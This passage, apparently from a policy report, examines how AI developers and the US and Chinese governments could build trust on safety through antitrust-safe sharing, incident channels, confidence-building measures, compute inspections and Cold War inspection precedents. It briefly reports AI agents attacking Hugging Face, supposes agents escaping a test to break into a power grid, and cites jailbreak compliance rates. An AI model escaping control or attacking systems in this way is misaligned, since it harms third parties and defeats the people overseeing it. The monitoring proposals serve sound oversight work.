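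Sharing safety findings is the form of cooperation that carries the least risk under competition law. If OpenAI tells Google how a criminal got past its safeguards, both companies can make better products and neither has agreed to compete less. American competition authorities said something similar in 2014, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. The risk grows if the companies also discuss prices, customers or release dates. A warning about a dangerous capability can reveal that a new model is nearly ready, so lawyers will want to limit what the warning contains.

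Common standards are usually lawful too, but that depends partly on how they are set. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic pipes out of an influential safety code. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company that organised this could be liable under competition law. An AI standards body run by the largest developers would face similar suspicion if it required tests that only they could afford. The legal risk would be lower if smaller companies and independent experts had votes, and if companies could appeal the body's decisions.

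An agreed slowdown carries the most legal risk. If three developers promised each other not to train a larger model for six months, they would be agreeing to limit what they produce and how fast they improve it. Their best defence would be public safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an association can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

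European regulators have treated these kinds of cooperation differently even within one industry. In 2021 the European Commission found that German carmakers had colluded not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do better. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission did not object to other parts of the carmakers' cooperation, including work on quality standards and a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The case suggests that regulators will look closely at any promise by competitors to improve their products more slowly, although the comparison is imperfect because AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one.

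Developers have several lawful ways to slow down. Each can pause on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, and tell the public why. It can also publish the conditions under which it would pause, as long as it decides on them independently. However, a series of announcements that look like negotiation could be used as evidence of a secret agreement. Companies are generally free to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, and the employees' petition also appeals to the government.

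Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect developers, because officials can't waive competition law by approving of an agreement. Congress could pass an exemption. The president could also try to use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, but it is untested for a pause in AI training.

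The legal risk also weakens trust. A company that wants to slow down can't safely ask its competitors for a promise in return, so it has to guess what they will do from their public statements and actions. It may also suspect that a competitor is using the law as an excuse. The authorities could remove both problems with little effort by stating clearly which safety agreements they would accept.

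### Who is left out

Each arrangement covers a different group of developers. Microsoft and Amazon have published safety frameworks and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but have not signed the White House Accord. Cohere and Mistral have not signed it either, and no Chinese developer has. Only three companies are known to be planning the Authority.

Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors are writing the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that some were unhappy about rules the White House was discussing with leading companies. In September Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His company would benefit from weaker rules for small developers, but the history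 of the steel pipe makers suggests his concern is reasonable.

The Cato Institute raises the related problem of a new developer that reaches the frontier without signing the accord. Courts might eventually treat the accord's four layers as the normal standard of care and hold the newcomer to it, but that would take a lawsuit and probably years.

A single developer outside the agreements can lead A to rush even when A trusts its partners. Suppose A is 95% sure that each of five partners will hold back, and treats each as independent. The chance that all five hold back is then about 77%, above the two-thirds that A needs. Suppose a sixth developer, outside every agreement, could build an equally dangerous model. To stay above two-thirds, A must be at least 86% sure that this developer will also hold back. If A knows nothing about it and assumes a 50% chance, the chance that all six hold back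 falls to 39%, and A rushes.

The insiders therefore have a practical reason to make joining easy. They could offer smaller companies a vote on standards, cheaper audits and access to shared safety research, and apply the most expensive requirements only to developers whose models cross a capability threshold. A small company years from the frontier doesn't threaten anyone's lead yet, so it can join without giving up much, and it would already be open to inspection if it caught up.

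## Whether commitments can build trust between American and Chinese developers

A vote on standards or a cheaper audit might persuade a small Canadian developer to join a voluntary framework with its American rivals, but it would do much less to persuade DeepSeek or Alibaba. The United States and China treat each other as military rivals, so developers in each country have to decide whether to trust the other country's government as well as its companies.

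### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to make the Seoul commitments, and it missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. In January 2025, a month before the deadline, the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which makes it hard for American companies to supply Zhipu with technology. The government accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's military, and Zhipu said the accusation had no factual basis. There is no evidence that the listing caused Zhipu to miss the deadline, but other Chinese companies could see that signing an international safety pledge had not earned Zhipu better treatment from the US government.

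In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the country's industry ministry. They promised to make staff responsible for safety, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and support safety research. Most of these promises resemble the Seoul text, but the companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if they could not stay below them. An American competitor can infer that DeepSeek accepts the idea of safety testing, but not what it would do after an alarming result.

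Chinese developers have had less reason to publish promises because their government already controls releases. Since August 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The required tests mostly cover prohibited content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework to put more emphasis on weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but the framework is not legally binding. A Chinese developer without a published policy may therefore be tightly supervised, but its foreign competitors still learn little because the regulators don't publish the evidence behind their decisions.

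DeepSeek has voluntarily disclosed a little about safety, but far less than a safety framework would. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, the company described safety tests and acknowledged that openly shared models are easier to jailbreak.

### A Chinese framework beside OpenAI's

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, is the Chinese text most like an American safety framework. It comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes that society should not tolerate, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model may be approaching a red line. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones.

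| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A method recommended to developers in general | One company's own policy |
| Thresholds | Yellow lines and red lines | High and Critical |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, large-scale manipulation, automated research, self-replication, deception by models | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, self-improvement |
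| Safeguards at the lower threshold | Stronger protections and a controlled release | Sufficient safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Stopping at the higher threshold | Suspend development, deployment or both | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

The two designs are similar enough that an engineer who knows one can understand the other. The Chinese framework covers more dangers, but no leading Chinese company has to follow it. DeepSeek, for example, could release a model in the red zone without breaking a promise.

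Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested models from both countries against the thresholds. It reported in 2025 that no model had crossed a red line and that most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks too. Anthropic had activated stronger protections two months earlier because it could not rule out a similar danger in one of its models. Researchers in the two countries can therefore judge the same kind of evidence similarly, which they would need to do before a promise about thresholds could reassure the other side.

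### Why trust is harder across the border

A government can force a company to break its promises. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese executive who sincerely promised to restrict a model might have to hand it to the security services. An American developer that completely trusts DeepSeek's engineers therefore still has to guess what the Chinese government will ask of them. A Chinese competitor has similar doubts about American companies. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, and a government that can stop a release might also demand access to a model for its armed forces.

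Outsiders also find out less about Chinese companies. Much of what is known about OpenAI's failures in 2026 came from reporters, the company it attacked, employees who posted their side of the story after being dismissed, and a state attorney general who could demand records. Chinese courts and journalists have much less freedom to embarrass a company the government considers important, and an American court would struggle to obtain records from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Chinese developers therefore know far more about OpenAI's accidents than OpenAI knows about theirs, which can mislead both sides into thinking the more open company is the more dangerous one.

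Export controls and fear of spying limit private contact. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. American export rules generally exempt published research, so companies can exchange public frameworks freely, but a private technical discussion may need a licence. Personal contact has also become riskier. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia stepped down that autumn after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. An American safety researcher might well hesitate before arranging a private call with a counterpart in Beijing.

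The last difficulty is that leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, and users can train the safeguards away, so the company's last chance to exercise restraint is when it decides whether to release. If Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, and publish a model's weights as soon as they match an American model, the American model's safeguards protect the public from a given kind of abuse for only about that long.

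Publishing a model's weights does make it easier for outsiders to test the model. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's models and tested them on its own computers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre is part of a government that wants American models to win customers, but anyone who doubts its results can download the same weights and repeat the tests. Chinese laboratories can't download the weights of Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest models. Outsiders can't learn from DeepSeek's weights whether it tested for such weaknesses before releasing its models, or whether it has a stronger unreleased model.

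### Dangers that both countries share

The United States and China can each want the other to avoid an AI accident even if they dislike each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing exposes each country to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new and would harm the winner as well as the loser.

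Suppose the United States and China have one developer each, and each developer has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster if it rushes and a 2% chance if it holds back. These percentages are invented, and the two risks are assumed to be independent.

| | China holds | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds** | 4% | 12% |
| **The United States rushes** | 12% | 19% |

If both countries are rushing and the United States alone decides to hold back, the chance of disaster falls from 19% to 12%. If China then holds back too, it falls to 4%. Nearly half of the total benefit therefore requires no trust. This may not persuade a government that fears defeat more than disaster, since holding back alone may still mean losing the race. But because the danger is shared, holding back alone is less wasteful than it would be in an ordinary commercial contest.

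Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. If they are right, American haste could create the competitor it is meant to defeat. They recommend that the United States make its own AI safer while cooperating with China on safety. By contrast, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November that American developers need to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

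Bessent nevertheless accepts that some dangers are shared. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quotes him as hoping that the two countries would agree on how to handle the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attackers who work for no government. A criminal group could use a stolen or openly released model to shut down hospitals in either country. Cooperation against such a group is easier than a general slowdown, because neither government would have to give up a weapon it wants.

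### The official talks of 2026

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round while Joe Biden was president. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng revived the talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called their meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at the end of it the two governments agreed to set up a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

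Each government published its own version of the agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government wrote of an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and apart from the name they match almost word for word. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Americans expected the next exchange by November, the Chinese in November. The difference in name could later cause disagreement about which incidents to report. If an ordinary chatbot gave thousands of people the same dangerous medical advice, one side might think it should be reported while the other might think it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

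In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more practical agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). 世界新聞網's *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會* reports that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event and called cooperation between the two countries indispensable to governing AI. The exchange of testing practices is the part of the agenda closest to safety frameworks. If officials agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, developers in both countries could apply the same test, and each side would at least know what the other meant by a pass.

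Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua did not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. A day later, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly documented because neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they have not explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations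 count as major.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. The officials may have met and kept their discussions private, or they may have postponed the meeting. Either way, the dialogue has not yet given developers in either country new evidence about those in the other.

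An AI agreement reached through trade negotiations is more likely to take effect than one between technical experts, because Bessent and He are powerful officials who meet often. But a quarrel over minerals or tariffs could also end the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, China threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules.

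### What the incident channel needs

A channel for AI incidents could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose an American developer's agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. If Washington could explain within hours that the cause was a failed test, name the developer and share technical details for stopping the agents, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. The example is fairly realistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

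A government can't use a channel to share news of an incident until it knows about the incident. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to connect it to its own agents. A channel would not have helped during those four days because nobody in Washington could have known what to tell Beijing. No general federal law requires a developer to report such an incident, and California's 15-day deadline applies to reports to a state office. Since late 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A federal requirement to report quickly would therefore make the channel more useful than better telephone equipment would.

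Officials also need to agree on what calls for a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has stated publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the threshold is too low, the channel will fill with reports of minor faults. If each government decides for itself what to report, it can leave out incidents that embarrass it. A short list of reportable incidents would help. It could include any AI agent entering a computer system in the other country without permission, and any theft of the weights of a model above a stated capability threshold.

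Even a well-designed channel fails if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to speak to him even though the two armed forces already had a telephone line. China's government later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, but the atmosphere is likely to be bad in any crisis.

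### Other ways to build confidence

A hotline is one of several confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without giving up weapons or agreeing about much else. In January 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on adapting such measures to AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) describes the resulting ideas. The table lists six of these measures and what each might do between the United States and China.

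| Measure | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | One government can explain an accident before the other treats it as an attack | The other side may not answer |
| Sharing incidents | Each side can look for the same failure in its own systems | A government can hide the most embarrassing cases |
| System cards, which are public documents on a model's abilities and limits | Rivals learn what a developer tested and found | The developer writes the document |
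| Marks that identify AI-made content | Officials can recognise a faked video of a leader's order | People can often remove the marks |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Officials discover misunderstandings before a real crisis | Participants may reveal their own weaknesses |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Both sides measure a danger in the same way | Some tests contain hazardous knowledge |

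American developers already publish system cards, and Chinese developers publish technical reports that sometimes serve part of the same purpose. Table-top exercises are probably the best next step, because they are cheap and fill a gap in the Shenzhen understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He wants countries to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Retired officials and engineers could spend two days working through the power company example, without bringing any model weights, to find out where their governments would misread each other.

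These measures are useful even between countries that expect each other to cheat, since neither wants an accidental war. They are less useful to a developer deciding whether to delay a model, because Anthropic could know that Beijing will answer the telephone and still not know whether DeepSeek is about to release a more dangerous system.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Joint research could build trust between American and Chinese engineers, but much safety research also makes models more useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents but also improve a military planning tool. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines how far cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm.

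"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: research on ways to verify that parties are keeping an agreement about AI, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing a model or responding to an incident. Both avoid the worst leaks of sensitive technology. A company can explain how it decides when to run a test without handing over the model, and a tool that detects whether a chip is in use doesn't improve anyone's AI.

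Another advantage of research on verification is that engineers from both countries can do it together. If American engineers designed an inspection device alone, Chinese officials would suspect a hidden way to spy on them. If the two countries' engineers designed it together in public and tried to break it, both governments would have some reason to believe its results. The engineers could do this years before the governments agreed to install the device anywhere.

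Bessent hopes to exchange practices for testing models before release, which fits this approach if the exchange covers only procedures. Officials might agree, for example, to test after each major stage of training without revealing the questions. Sharing the content of the tests needs more care, because a good biology test may include questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and the method that draws out a model's full ability can also help someone misuse it.

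### Checking each other's computing power

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". The computers that train frontier models are easier to count, because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes international checks that rely on these computers being easier to count. He estimates that only five to ten large companies matter, and that one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain. By comparison, between 6 and 59 companies make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control.

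Under Belfield's plan, each country would first regulate its own developers. A company would notify its government before a frontier training run and later submit an assessment of the risks. Auditors would receive regular, anonymous reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. Inspectors could then visit to check that the chips were where the reports placed them and that nobody had tampered with them. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country's system worked.

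In one proposed check, an auditor sends randomly chosen chips a cryptographic task that each chip can finish on time only if it isn't busy with something else. If the answer comes late, the chip may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself, which protects trade secrets.

Random checks can catch a company that misuses even a small share of its chips. Suppose a company declares that all the chips in a data centre are idle but secretly trains a model on 5% of them. If an auditor challenges 60 chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one busy chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But the chance is zero if the company trains the model in an undeclared data centre. International checks therefore have to track where chips go after they leave the factory, and Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced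 chip its own number.

Belfield proposes to persuade countries to join by letting only those that accept the checks import advanced chips. This incentive has probably weakened for China since he wrote. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can legally buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were many years behind, but a country determined to make its own chips has less reason to open its data centres in exchange for foreign chips. Chips made in China would also not appear in an American registry.

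The plan also assumes that better models will continue to need much more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. An inspector checking computing power could also confirm only that a company had paused a large training run, not that the finished model had good safeguards.

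Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. The idea could appeal to officials who don't favour a halt, since the same equipment would let them check compliance with a more modest agreement. But Barnett and Scher list difficulty among its main drawbacks, and they leave many practical problems as research questions, including which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt.

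Governments will spy on each other in the meantime. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power supply, and stolen documents can reveal what a company is training. Spying gives a government some of the evidence inspectors would provide, but the government can rarely show it to a company deciding whether to wait.

### Military exercises in Europe before and after inspection

Europe's Cold War rivals tried declarations for eleven years before they accepted inspections. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to give at least 21 days' notice of any military exercise in Europe with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The promise was political and not legally binding, much like a safety framework.

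The announcements had some value because an army moving towards a border looks the same at first whether it is training or preparing to attack. A general who has known about the exercise for three weeks has less reason to panic. Regular announcements also made an unannounced exercise stand out. Governments on both sides announced many exercises over the following years, although Western countries invited observers more often than the Soviet Union and its allies did.

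The system failed when the stakes rose. In September 1981, while Poland's communist government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union held the Zapad-81 exercise near the Polish border with about 100,000 troops. It gave notice but left out required details such as the number of troops, and the US government accused it of breaking its Helsinki promise. The US could cite the shared text to say exactly what was missing, as critics of AI developers can cite published frameworks. But the Americans had no right to inspect the exercise, and the promise didn't limit how large or threatening an exercise could be.

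The same 35 countries agreed to stricter rules in Stockholm in 1986. They lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice to 42 days. More importantly, any of them could demand an inspection, which the country concerned could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request. American officers first used this right in August 1987, to watch a Soviet exercise near Minsk. That December the two superpowers signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range land-based missiles, which provided for much more intrusive inspections.

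The declarations deserve only part of the credit for this. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, and without him the Soviet Union might have kept refusing inspections. The declarations probably made his decision easier to carry out, because officials already had common definitions, a record of disputes about them, and a fairly clear idea of what an inspector would need to see.

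American and Chinese developers are closer to the Helsinki rules of 1975 than to the Stockholm rules of 1986. Companies in both countries have published some promises, but with different thresholds, and neither government has a right to inspect anything in the other country. An AI version of the Helsinki rules could require notice before any training run above a stated amount of computing power. A version of the Stockholm rules could let each country choose three of the other's declared data centres to visit each year. Three visits would miss a lot, but a company planning to cheat could not know which sites the inspectors would choose. Inspectors could count chips and check when they were busy, much as inspectors near Minsk could count tanks, but they would need the developer's own records to learn whether a model had passed its safety tests.
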